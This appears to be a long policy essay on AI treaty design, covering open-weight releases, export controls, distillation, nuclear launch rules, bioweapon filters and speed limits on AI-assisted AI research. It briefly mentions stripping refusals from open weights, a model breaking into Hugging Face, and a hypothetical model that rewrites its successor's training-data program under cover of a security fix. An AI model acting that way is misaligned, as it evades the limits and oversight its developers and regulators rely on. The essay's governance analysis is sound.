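States can punish a user only if one of them can identify and arrest that person. Suppose a company in country A publishes the weights of a strong coding model, and a website in country B hosts them. Someone in country C downloads the model, removes its refusals and uses it to write ransomware, which locks a hospital's computers in country D. All four countries have signed a treaty against using AI for such attacks and made that use a crime.

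| Country | Who is there | What its authorities can do | What may stop them |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Developer | Question the company | It broke no law by publishing the weights |
| B | Host | Order the site to delete the files and hand over download records | The records may contain no names, and other copies exist |
| C | User | Search the user's home, make an arrest and hold a trial | They may not know who did it, or may not want to act |
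| D | Victim | Examine the hospital's servers and charge the user | They can't search or arrest anyone in C without C's consent |

C has jurisdiction over the attack because the user acted there, and D has jurisdiction because the harm occurred there. If the user is a citizen of a fifth country, that country may have jurisdiction too. Prosecution is difficult because the suspect is in C while the evidence is in D.

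The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which around 80 countries have joined, already deals with this problem for hacking. A party that refuses to extradite one of its own citizens must, if asked, refer the case to its own prosecutors. Russia and China have not joined. In 2019 the United States charged two Russians over malware used to steal from bank accounts, but Russia's constitution forbids extraditing Russian citizens.

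An AI treaty could copy the duty to extradite or prosecute, and could require hosts and cloud companies to preserve records when another party asks. These measures would help against ordinary criminals but would do nothing if the user worked for C's intelligence service.

Country D might prefer to pursue the developer, which has a known address and can pay for the damage. But the developer did not breach the ban on use, and a court in A would have little reason to enforce a judgment against it. For D to have a claim, the treaty would need to regulate publishing the weights.

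### A gap of months and an amendment of years

A closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private, usually reaches a given capability first. AISI measured how long open-weight models take to catch up at hacking. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, then had some models attack simulated company networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

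GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated networks, it was nearly seven months behind. AISI gives the network result less weight because it tested fewer networks than tasks. Through most of 2025, the gap between open-weight and closed models had been six to ten months.

Epoch AI's latest estimate of the gap, from October 2026, is six to seven months for hacking. In May it found an average gap of four months across all the abilities it measures. The strongest open-weight models have come from Chinese laboratories since 2025, according to the Atlantic Council. The top open-weight model in Epoch's October comparison was GLM-5.3, from Z.ai, and other strong models come from Moonshot AI and DeepSeek.

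The gap between open-weight and closed models may widen again. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that Z.ai's next flagship model has been delayed by American limits on the use of overseas data centres and by measures against distillation (training a model on another model's answers). AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026.

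Even if open models took twice as long to match closed ones, they would still do so well before states could change a treaty. After the Novichok attack in England, three states proposed in October 2018 that the Chemical Weapons Convention list such agents, and the change took effect 20 months later, in June 2020. In December 2001, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted an amendment extending it to civil wars, which took effect 29 months later. If a closed model first showed a dangerous ability in January 2027 and states proposed a treaty change that same month, a change as fast as the one on Novichok agents would take effect in September 2028.

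| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| An open-weight model has the same ability, after 4 to 7 months | May to August 2027 |
| A new entry takes effect as quickly as the Novichok listing | September 2028 |
| An amendment adopted in January 2027 takes effect as slowly as the CCW's | June 2029 |

Even in the faster case, the open-weight model would have been public for at least a year before the new rule applied. States therefore need to agree in advance on which capability triggers a limit and on an authority that can apply it within weeks.

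### The arguments over release

Open weights have benefits that access through a provider can't fully replace. Researchers can study a model's internal workings, and AISI relies on this for some of its safety research. Hospitals and companies can keep sensitive data on their own computers. Openness also helps competition. Brookings argues that a closed provider will build only a limited number of products around its model, while anyone can adapt an open one to a specialised task.

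Governments also worry about depending on a foreign company. Fortune (2026) reported in June that countries were looking for alternatives after the United States limited foreign access to Anthropic's models. A country that holds a copy of an open-weight model can't lose access to it that way. But Sharma (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Chinese companies give away the weights and sell the services around them, which creates a different dependency. CFG thinks open-weight models will benefit Europe's sovereignty only if Europe also invests in safety.

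Defenders can use open-weight models too. When OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face in July, the platform used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can prevent millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, faster than a hospital can.

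An experiment by Epoch AI supports Papadatos. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders had already repaired the flaws, but an attacker could still have used them against people waiting for the update.

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, doubt that any limit on the spread of models can last. Nuclear controls work because weapons need plutonium or enriched uranium, which few countries can supply. They argue that AI has no equivalent and that even chips are smuggled in large numbers. They prefer international standards for the safe use of widely available systems, but they accept that controls can gain time, as Toner argues. A delay of a few months matters little for general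 writing skills but could matter a great deal for an ability to find flaws in hospital software.

### Current policy in China, the United States and the EU

Chinese policy supports open weights while giving the state more control. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for open-source AI and also for security and controllability. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) concluded that Beijing had not decided how to balance openness and control.

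In October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to Xie and Huang's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026), developers that publish such technology as open source would get automatic licences, and anything already public would be outside the controls. Supplying a restricted model for installation on a foreign customer's computers could require an ordinary licence, so a company might find it easier to publish a model than to supply it to a single foreign customer. Developers have had to register certain transfers abroad since the day of the announcement. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered and completed open releases within a week, according to Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026).

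The United States has no general limit on publishing weights. The Next Web reports that a voluntary White House framework for reviewing frontier models' hacking abilities does not so far cover open models. Uren (2026) wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* in July that the administration seemed certain to put some Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, which restricts exports to them. By mid-October it had not done so over open-weight models, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). It was relying on narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases. American companies also oppose prohibition. In August, Microsoft (2026) published an industry letter whose signatories concede that developers lose control of weights after release but argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use.

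The EU's AI Act excuses developers of free and open-source models from some documentation duties. The exemption doesn't normally cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or smaller ones that the European Commission designates. Epoch AI estimates that several strong open-weight models fall below that threshold. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and scored close to OpenAI's GPT-5, which took roughly eleven times as many by a more speculative estimate. The Act's bans on certain uses also apply to open systems, but regulators have to find the person who breaks them.

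### A rule at the last point of control

Before publication, one company holds the weights and at least one government has authority over that company. A rule on release can use that moment:

> No developer shall publish a model's weights until the authority has tested the model for the abilities listed in the annex, without external filters and after attempts to remove its refusals. Nobody shall publish the weights of a model that reaches the level set for any of those abilities.

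A rule that nobody may publish the weights of a dangerous model is based on capability, but it is less restrictive than a ban on training because a company may still build the model and sell filtered access to it. The rule also covers people who retrain a harmless open-weight model and publish a dangerous version.

DeepSeek adopted a voluntary rule of this kind in December 2026. It compares each new model with existing ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It tests the model without filters before publishing the weights, and publication requires separate approval from release on its online service. The table is based on ChinaTechNews and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

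| Result in any one area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|
| Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| At least as strong as that model, but below the leading closed models | Further risk analysis, safeguards and approval by an ethics committee |
| At least as strong as the leading closed models | Committee approval and documented evidence of a safety margin below the company's "red lines" |

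The comparison with existing models updates automatically, unlike a treaty's text. It also reflects how little danger publishing a weaker model adds when a stronger one is already public. But a single careless developer anywhere can raise the first line for everyone else by publishing a stronger model. DeepSeek's red lines might stop this from continuing indefinitely, but they rely on expert judgement, and the company doesn't promise to publish its full analysis. A treaty should therefore set fixed levels in its annex and let the authority lift a limit once an equally capable model is public.

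The treaty also needs a waiting period before developers publish a model's weights. Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July, according to Sharma. AISI had planned to test the model's hacking abilities only after publication, when the release could no longer be reversed. A developer could instead offer the model through its own service for two or three months while the authority tests it and defenders prepare.

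A rule on releasing model weights would need effective law in China first, because the leading publishers of open-weight models are based there. DeepSeek already tests its models without filters and approves publication separately, so its main new obligation would be to let someone outside the company decide whether to publish.

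## Controlling exports of model weights by capability and by end use

A developer that keeps its weights private may still send a copy to a chosen customer, such as a cloud company abroad. Governments already regulate transfers like this through export law, which combines rules based on capability with rules based on end use. A control list describes items by what they can do, and exporting a listed item generally requires a licence. A catch-all clause requires a licence for even an unlisted item if the exporter knows of a forbidden end use or end user, or if the government has warned it of one.

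### Lists and catch-all clauses

The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on a common list of dual-use goods, software and technology, and each member puts the list into its own law. Many entries give technical measurements, such as the accuracy of a machine tool. In the 1980s Iraq equipped its weapons programmes partly with ordinary machinery that no list covered, and Western governments responded by adding catch-all clauses.

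The American clauses are in Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations, and the main European ones are in Articles 4 and 5 of EU Regulation 2021/821. The table shows the clauses that matter most for AI.

| Rule | Forbidden use or user | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Part 744, weapons clauses | Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and missiles | The exporter knows, or the government informs it |
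| Part 744, section 744.22 | Military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia | The exporter knows, or the government informs it |
| Part 744, Entity List | Companies and institutions that the government has named | The name is on the list |
| EU Article 4 | Weapons of mass destruction, some military uses in countries under an arms embargo, and parts for illegally exported arms | The national authority informs the exporter, or the exporter knows and must notify the authority, which then decides |
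| EU Article 5 | Internal repression or serious violations of human rights, using items designed for covert surveillance | The same as Article 4, after the exporter's own checks |

Under the American rules, an exporter "knows" something if it is aware of a high probability that it is true. Officials can infer that awareness if the exporter deliberately avoided finding out. EU countries may extend Article 4 to exporters that only have grounds to suspect a covered end use.

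The European clauses would rarely apply to a general-purpose model. Article 5 covers only items "specially designed" for covert surveillance, a test much like the one in the blinding laser protocol. The military part of Article 4 mainly covers items used to produce weapons or built into them. It probably would not stop an embargoed army from using a model to plan operations.

These controls largely exclude published software. CFG notes that both the Wassenaar list and the EU regulation leave out software that is "generally available to the public". American law goes further and excludes most published software from the export regulations altogether, so the catch-all clauses on exports don't apply to it either.

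### The control on closed weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, first added model weights to its control list in January 2025 through its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The new entry, classification 4E091, covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and exporters needed a licence to export them to any country. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, by the law firm Wiley, describes an exception for companies headquartered in certain allied and partner countries.

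The entry did not cover published weights, because nobody can contain them in practice, as Reddie explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Oddly, this meant a developer would have needed a licence to send its weights to a single university in Brazil but not to publish them worldwide. Closed models weaker than the best open-weight model were also exempt, so the control would have loosened automatically as open models improved.

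The entry never had any practical effect. On 13 May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework, two days before most companies had to comply. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, until a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed 4E091, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

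No new list entry for model weights has replaced the one that counted operations. By late 2026 the United States relied on catch-all clauses, orders to individual companies, and controls on the chips that run the models. A new entry could describe dangerous abilities instead, but an earlier attempt to list software by its function went badly.

### The "intrusion software" episode

In December 2013 Wassenaar's members added controls aimed at companies that sold spyware to repressive governments. They defined "intrusion software" as software specially designed or modified to evade monitoring tools or defeat a computer's protections, and that either extracts or changes data or makes a program run instructions from outside. The controls covered the systems for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

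The definition accurately described spyware but also covered much of the work of protecting computers. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes a short program that exploits it, to show the manufacturer that the flaw is real. If the manufacturer was abroad, explaining how the program worked could count as exporting controlled technology. Companies that test their clients' defences also use tools that generate such programs.

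The EU adopted the controls at the end of 2014. The United States proposed its own version in May 2015, which drew more than 260 comments, most of them critical. Google said it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. The Commerce Department withdrew the proposal in order to rewrite it, and in 2016 the American government decided to renegotiate the controls themselves.

In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. They also narrowed the software control to tools for commanding and controlling intrusion software. The United States adopted the revised controls only in 2021, with an exception that allows many exports without a licence. An exporter can't use this exception if it knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a computer without the owner's permission.

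The Wassenaar members began with a description of what software does, then had to add exemptions for what people use it for. An entry for "models able to find and exploit software flaws" would need similar exemptions from the start, because defenders want that ability too. Adding the exemptions took four years, and the United States took another four to put them into its law. Open-weight models catch up with closed ones in far less time. Wassenaar also works by consensus and includes Russia, so its members are unlikely to agree on an entry for model weights soon.

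Putting an item on a control list also achieves little if officials grant licences too easily. Italy gave the spyware company Hacking Team a licence to export to dozens of countries. It revoked the licence in 2016, after leaked documents revealed the company's customers.

### When nothing is shipped

Most foreign customers only exchange requests and answers with a server in the developer's country. Whether this is an export became an urgent question on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter. Such a letter imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without the usual public consultation. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026).

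Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5 three days earlier, with safeguards against misuse for hacking. The letter covered that model and the more restricted Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person access, including its foreign employees in the United States. It could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The two sides disagreed about the danger. An official told Axios (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026) that another company claimed to have bypassed the safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to pause the release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described a narrow method that had revealed a few minor flaws, all of which other public models could find without any such method.

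According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter relied on a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on section 744.22, the clause on military intelligence. That clause concerns particular countries, but the department used it to require a licence for every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose. This in effect turned an end-use clause into a capability-based rule for two models.

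The letter also departed from the department's advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which held that using software on a remote server is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover such access.

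Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the government's best argument, that a foreign user could ask a model enough questions to train a copy from the answers. With ordinary programs, someone can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the version a computer runs, but giving that version to a foreigner in the United States doesn't count as an export. The article argues that the possibility of copying shouldn't make access to a model an export either.

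Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, for example if they contain information necessary to develop a cyber weapon subject to export rules. A rule on this basis would be more precise, because a cooking recipe would need no licence while a working cyberattack might. But the letter is hard to defend on this ground because it named the models rather than any category of answer.

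The department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic promised, among other things, to detect and address security risks, according to DW. It reserved the right to reimpose them, Cybersecurity News (2026) reports. An Anthropic customer had sued a week earlier, but whether access is an export was still unsettled when the controls ended.

One American end-use rule applies even when nothing is exported. Section 744.6 of the Export Administration Regulations forbids Americans and American companies to support certain activities without a licence, including work on chemical and biological weapons anywhere. Support includes services, so a developer that knowingly let a foreign weapons laboratory use its model would need a licence even if the weights never left its servers.

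The EU defines exporting to include making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU. This clearly covers letting a customer abroad download model weights from a European server. As in the United States, it is less clear whether giving a customer only the model's answers counts as an export. The EU also controls technical assistance to foreign weapons programmes, but only for items on its control list, which has no entry for model weights. Member states can extend this control to unlisted items.

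### Attaching the rule to the chips

The rule that removed 4E091 deals with a different kind of remote access, renting chips. Chinese companies could not buy the most advanced American AI chips without a licence, but they could use the same chips in another country's data centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes part of this gap with a new clause, section 744.24.

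The clause requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. If a data centre takes on such customers later, it needs a licence then. The rule applies to the chips, so the data centre needs a licence even though nothing crosses a border when a Chinese engineer logs in. Commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

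This clause depends on the chip's capability, the customer's nationality and the purpose of the work. Its weak point may be the definition of "significant". Morrison Foerster gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", a score based on a chip's speed. An H100 chip scores about 15,800, so a customer could rent roughly 760 and stay below the limit. If each performs 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, they would perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ in a year, enough to train a model above the EU's compute threshold.

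The rule adds up the chips in data centres that share resources as a unified whole, which makes it harder for a customer to rent more by using several centres. Anyone training a single model across several sites would probably have to connect them in that way.

### A request for a copy

Suppose an American developer has a closed model that took 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. A cloud company in Malaysia asks for a copy of the weights so it can run the model on its own servers for local banks, which don't want to send their records abroad. The developer would have to work through three steps.

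1. **List check.** Under the January 2025 framework, the model was above the line of 10²⁶ operations and Malaysia was not among the favoured countries, so the developer would have needed a licence. In December 2026 there is no entry for weights. The developer should still check the other entries, including the one that grew out of the intrusion software episode, but a general assistant is not specially designed for hacking.
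2. **End-use and end-user check.** The developer compares the customer, its owners and its known clients with the Entity List. It then asks who will use the model and for what. If the company wants far more capacity than its banks could need, or won't name its other clients, the developer has to resolve those doubts before it sends anything.
3. **Licence decision.** If either check shows that a licence is necessary, officials decide whether the risk is acceptable. They could refuse, or they could approve the export on conditions, such as keeping the weights on named servers, letting inspectors visit and forbidding further training.

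Small changes in the facts would change the result.

| Customer | January 2025 framework | Rules in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Malaysian company, with no warning signs | Licence needed | No licence for the weights |
| A Japanese cloud company, with no warning signs | Exempt, subject to conditions | No licence for the weights |
| A company on the Entity List | Licence needed | Licence needed |
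| A company whose client is Chinese military intelligence, as the developer knows | Licence needed, and refusal likely | Licence needed, and refusal likely |
| A customer who only wants to use the model remotely | Outside the control on weights | Normally no licence, but the government has claimed the power to require one |

Whether an export needs a licence can also depend on who owns the customer. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended its restrictions on listed companies to firms at least half owned by those companies. It then suspended the change, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension through 10 January 2027. If a listed company owned 55% of the Malaysian firm, the developer could send the weights in December 2026 without a licence, provided its other checks found nothing, though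 the ownership would still be a warning sign. The same export in February 2027 might need a licence, even if the model and the customer had not changed.

Under the November rule, the developer in the original request could send the weights to Malaysia without a licence, even though exporters now need one to ship the advanced chips that would run them. Malaysia is one of five countries subject to this chip requirement, because of the risk that buyers will pass the chips on. This difference is defensible as long as the model is useless without many chips that only a few companies make, but it becomes less so as models of the same ability run on cheaper hardware.

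The EU control list has no entry for the weights, and Malaysia is not under an arms embargo. A European developer with the same customer would therefore need authorisation only if it knew of a link to weapons of mass destruction or illegally exported arms, or if its government told it of one. Member states can add national controls, so the requirements might still differ between France and Ireland.

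### Theft and copying through answers

Export controls depend on exporters applying for licences, so they don't stop thieves, who can copy model weights quickly. Copying 500 gigabytes, enough for the weights of some of the largest open models, would take a little over an hour on a connection of one gigabit per second. A licence can require the customer to protect its copy, but that doesn't protect the original on the developer's servers. A treaty that controlled exports would need a separate duty to secure the weights that applies to everyone who holds them, including developers that never export.

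Distillation, which trains a new model on an existing model's answers, avoids controls on weights because no weights are transferred. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of roughly 670 exchanges per account, no more than a busy programmer might have. Each answer was probably harmless on its own, so a filter for dangerous requests would not necessarily have stopped the exchanges.

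A model trained on another model's answers is usually an imperfect copy, and its makers still need chips to train it. Filters on the original model also help, because the copy can't learn much about pathogens if answers about them are blocked. But answers to ordinary programming questions may also teach it skills that are useful for hacking.

According to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, the American government had issued no comprehensive policy on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, by mid-October 2026. Anthropic was defending its models by stopping users from altering conversation history, which made the model's reasoning harder to extract, and by separating older models more strictly from newer ones. A treaty could forbid distilling another developer's model without permission. Inspectors would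 then have to examine training data, where a developer could disguise copied answers by rewording them.

Controls on one country's models also miss equivalent models from elsewhere. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyber attack in two of ten attempts, compared with three for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Ten attempts are too few to show which model is better, but the result makes it hard to justify blocking only one company. Chinese developers also released strong open-weight models around the time of the June letter. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work for published weights, but only at the right chokepoints.

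### Companies that choose their own customers

Developers have begun to run the same checks privately. In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders because of the model's hacking ability, much as a control list would. It then decided who got access based on who the customers were and what they wanted the model for, as under a catch-all clause.

Selective access has practical advantages over exporting a copy of the weights. The weights stay on servers the developer has approved, and the developer can close the account of a customer who misuses the model. The developer can also act immediately, while a government would have to write a rule first.

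By the end of June, companies' own selection of users differed little from government licensing. The Commerce Department's letter of 26 June let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the department's assessment of "diversion risks", which also concern officials when they license chips. OpenAI had received no such letter, but Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that it released GPT-5.6 on the same day to a short list of partners that the government had approved.

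Reddie worries that companies, whose commercial interests don't always match the public's, are becoming gatekeepers for strategically important technology. A government that makes the selection also has its own interests, and the June letter set out no public standard for getting on or off the list. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing of weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech. Prompt decisions and court review would be useful safeguards either way.

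Foreign defenders have the most to lose from these controls. Hospitals and power companies outside the United States face the same attackers as American ones, but the organisations that first regained access to Mythos 5 were American. Other suppliers noticed the opportunity, and Lawfare describes how the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". If a treaty allows developers or governments to restrict a model because of its hacking ability, it should also require them to give qualified defenders from every party access on the same terms. Otherwise states without a frontier developer would have little reason to join, and good reason to support whoever publishes the next comparable model.

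## Combining the two kinds of rule in one agreement

Export law combines a list of capabilities with a clause on end use, and a treaty on AI could do the same. The right mixture depends on the harm. For decisions to launch nuclear weapons, the treaty should rely almost entirely on rules about use. For biological weapons, it needs controls that apply before anyone misuses a model, as well as penalties for people who do. When AI automates AI research, the developer is also the user, so a rule on use is also a rule on development.

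### Nuclear launch decisions

In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed that people should control such decisions, but neither statement is legally binding.

More recent statements by the two governments are vaguer. At a White House summit in September 2026, Xi called for human control of AI while President Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). The two governments agreed to open a channel on AI safety (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). After another meeting in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI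 decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). By the end of the month, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", since an officer who types in a target's coordinates is involved without necessarily controlling the decision.

A treaty could be more exact:

> Only people may decide to use a nuclear weapon. No party shall let an AI system make that decision, or let it launch such a weapon without an order from an authorised person. No party shall give any software the codes and connections it would need to send a valid launch order by itself.

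The first two sentences are use-based. The last is capability-based, but it defines capability by what the software can access rather than how intelligent it is. A model that legally drafts reports at headquarters would become illegal if someone gave it launch codes. The sentence covers "any software" because simple automation could be just as dangerous. In the 1980s the Soviet Union introduced Perimeter, a system for ordering a nuclear strike if an attack had killed the country's leaders. According to former Soviet officers, a small crew in a bunker had to give the final approval. Removing that crew would breach the clause even if the software dated from the 1980s.

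Early warning, war planning and the guidance of a missile already in flight would be exempt. The warning exemption carries some risk. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged correctly that it was a false alarm. An officer with two minutes to approve a model's recommendation might not recognize a false alarm. The parties could therefore promise to give whoever decides at least one source of warning that doesn't depend on the same model.

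No nuclear state would let foreigners inspect its launch system. Instead, the head of each country's nuclear command could sign a yearly declaration of compliance, and other parties could raise suspicions through a channel like the one agreed in September. Suppose an engineer defects with plans showing that a model will order a launch whenever it estimates at least a 99% chance of an attack. Connecting the model to the launch system is already a breach, so other states could protest before any launch, though without a defector they would probably never learn of it.

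### Help with biological weapons

A combined clause on biological weapons can put different duties on the user, the developer and the provider:

> 1. No person shall use an AI system to develop a biological weapon, or supply an AI system to anyone they know intends to do so.
> 2. Before releasing a model trained with more computation than the threshold in the annex, or trained mainly on biological data, a developer shall submit it for testing. A model is controlled if its ability to help with biological weapons reaches the level set in the annex.
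> 3. No person shall publish the weights of a controlled model. Only laboratories that a party has registered may use a controlled model without filters.
> 4. Anyone who offers a controlled model to the public shall block at least 99% of the authority's test requests.

Paragraph 1 applies to the use of any model. The other paragraphs depend on a model's capabilities, although paragraph 4 also restricts what customers can do. Registered laboratories and approved testers are exempt from the filters but must still comply with paragraph 1.

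| Event | Who is in breach |
|---|---|
| A company publishes a model that fell below the level, and a terrorist uses it for weapons work | The terrorist |
| A vaccine laboratory lends its unfiltered account to an unregistered partner doing honest research | The laboratory and its partner |
| A student tricks a good filter and asks for help with a weapon | The student, if a court can establish the purpose, but not the provider |
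| A company releases a large model without submitting it for testing, and the model turns out to be harmless | The company |
| A government secretly trains a model for its own weapons programme | The government, though perhaps nobody finds out |

An inspector can measure compliance with the 99% standard. Suppose the authority sends 2,000 forbidden requests and the model answers 30 of them. The limit is 20, but some of the excess could be due to chance. A provider that exactly met the standard would do this badly only about one time in 50, so the authority could reasonably order it to improve its filter, but should perhaps run a second test before imposing a fine.

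Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional" treaty that would provide much of the institutions and procedures a combined agreement needs. Development above a compute threshold could continue unless public AI safety institutes found an unacceptable risk, in which case states would have to ensure it paused. The institutes would set and revise the threshold and examine models at intervals during development, with access to their inner workings. Accredited private auditors would check each developer's security and management. The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian models. Unlike some rival proposals, it would not exempt an international research laboratory.

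The proposal treats misuse only as one of the risks that institutes assess, so it would need a provision like paragraph 1. It also requires the institutes to be convinced that a model poses no unacceptable risk, which current tests can't establish. Paragraph 2 only requires them to judge whether the model has reached a stated level.

Either version depends on states accepting each other's results. An institute might get security clearance to examine only its own country's models, so the United States would have to trust China's findings about Chinese models, and vice versa. Scholefield and colleagues noted in 2025 that China had no single official institute, though researchers had identified five bodies that together did similar work. Letting a third country's institute write some of the test questions and observe the test could reduce distrust.

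States without frontier developers would also need a reason to join. Under another proposal in the same review, an international body would certify countries that meet its standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. The review cites research finding that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement.

### AI systems that automate AI research

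On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive outlined a possible American law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The law would include risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and control over the pace of the whole industry.

Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test models for biological, cybersecurity and loss-of-control risks. The government could block a release, or even internal training, through a defined administrative process (Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

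The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a developer could not use a model "with significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially. This rule already combines the two kinds, because a model's capability triggers it but it restricts a use. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

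A treaty clause might read:

> For 90 days after training a significantly more capable model, a developer shall not use the model or its answers to improve another model's capabilities. A model is "significantly more capable" if it exceeds the developer's strongest model that has completed a waiting period by at least the margin set in the annex. After the 90 days, a named person shall approve the design, training and selection of each successor.

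The second sentence prevents a developer from avoiding the wait by improving a model in small steps. Suppose the margin is ten points on an agreed test, and a developer makes three updates of four points each. If the treaty compared each model only with the one before, none of the updates would trigger the rule. Compared with the last model that completed a wait, the third update is 12 points better and does trigger it. The words "or its answers" stop the developer from training an older model on the new one's output and using the older model instead.

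Developers could still test the new model, sell access to it and use it for security or safety research. Inspectors inside the company, whose authority it can't withdraw, would check its records. In one possible breach, inspectors find in the logs on day 20 that the new model rewrote the program that selects training data for the next one. The company says the model was repairing a security flaw. The inspectors would compare the old and new versions of the program, and if the new one also made training more efficient, the exemption for security research should not apply.

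A 90-day wait delays progress by less than 90 days, because researchers can carry on with the older model. Suppose building the next model would take 120 days with the new model's help and twice as long with the old one. During the wait, the company completes work that would have taken 45 days with the new model. The remaining work takes 75 days, so the project takes 165 days in total, which is a delay of 45 days. If the new model made the work only a fifth faster, the delay would be 15 days. The same waiting period therefore causes a longer delay as models become more useful for research.

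*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a forecast by the AI Futures Project, which studies how fast AI might develop. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The forecast is very uncertain, and it generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Lifland calls the plan a step in the right direction but would make the wait longer, and prefers a cap on the computing power companies use for AI research.

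Lifland's larger disagreement concerns China. He argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. The November plan relies on export controls, blocks on remote access to data centres, better security and action against distillation to keep China from catching up, though the September essay had also called for coordination with Beijing. A national waiting period can't give safety research enough time if Lifland is right about how long it needs. If he is wrong, it might, and other countries could also see how such a rule works.

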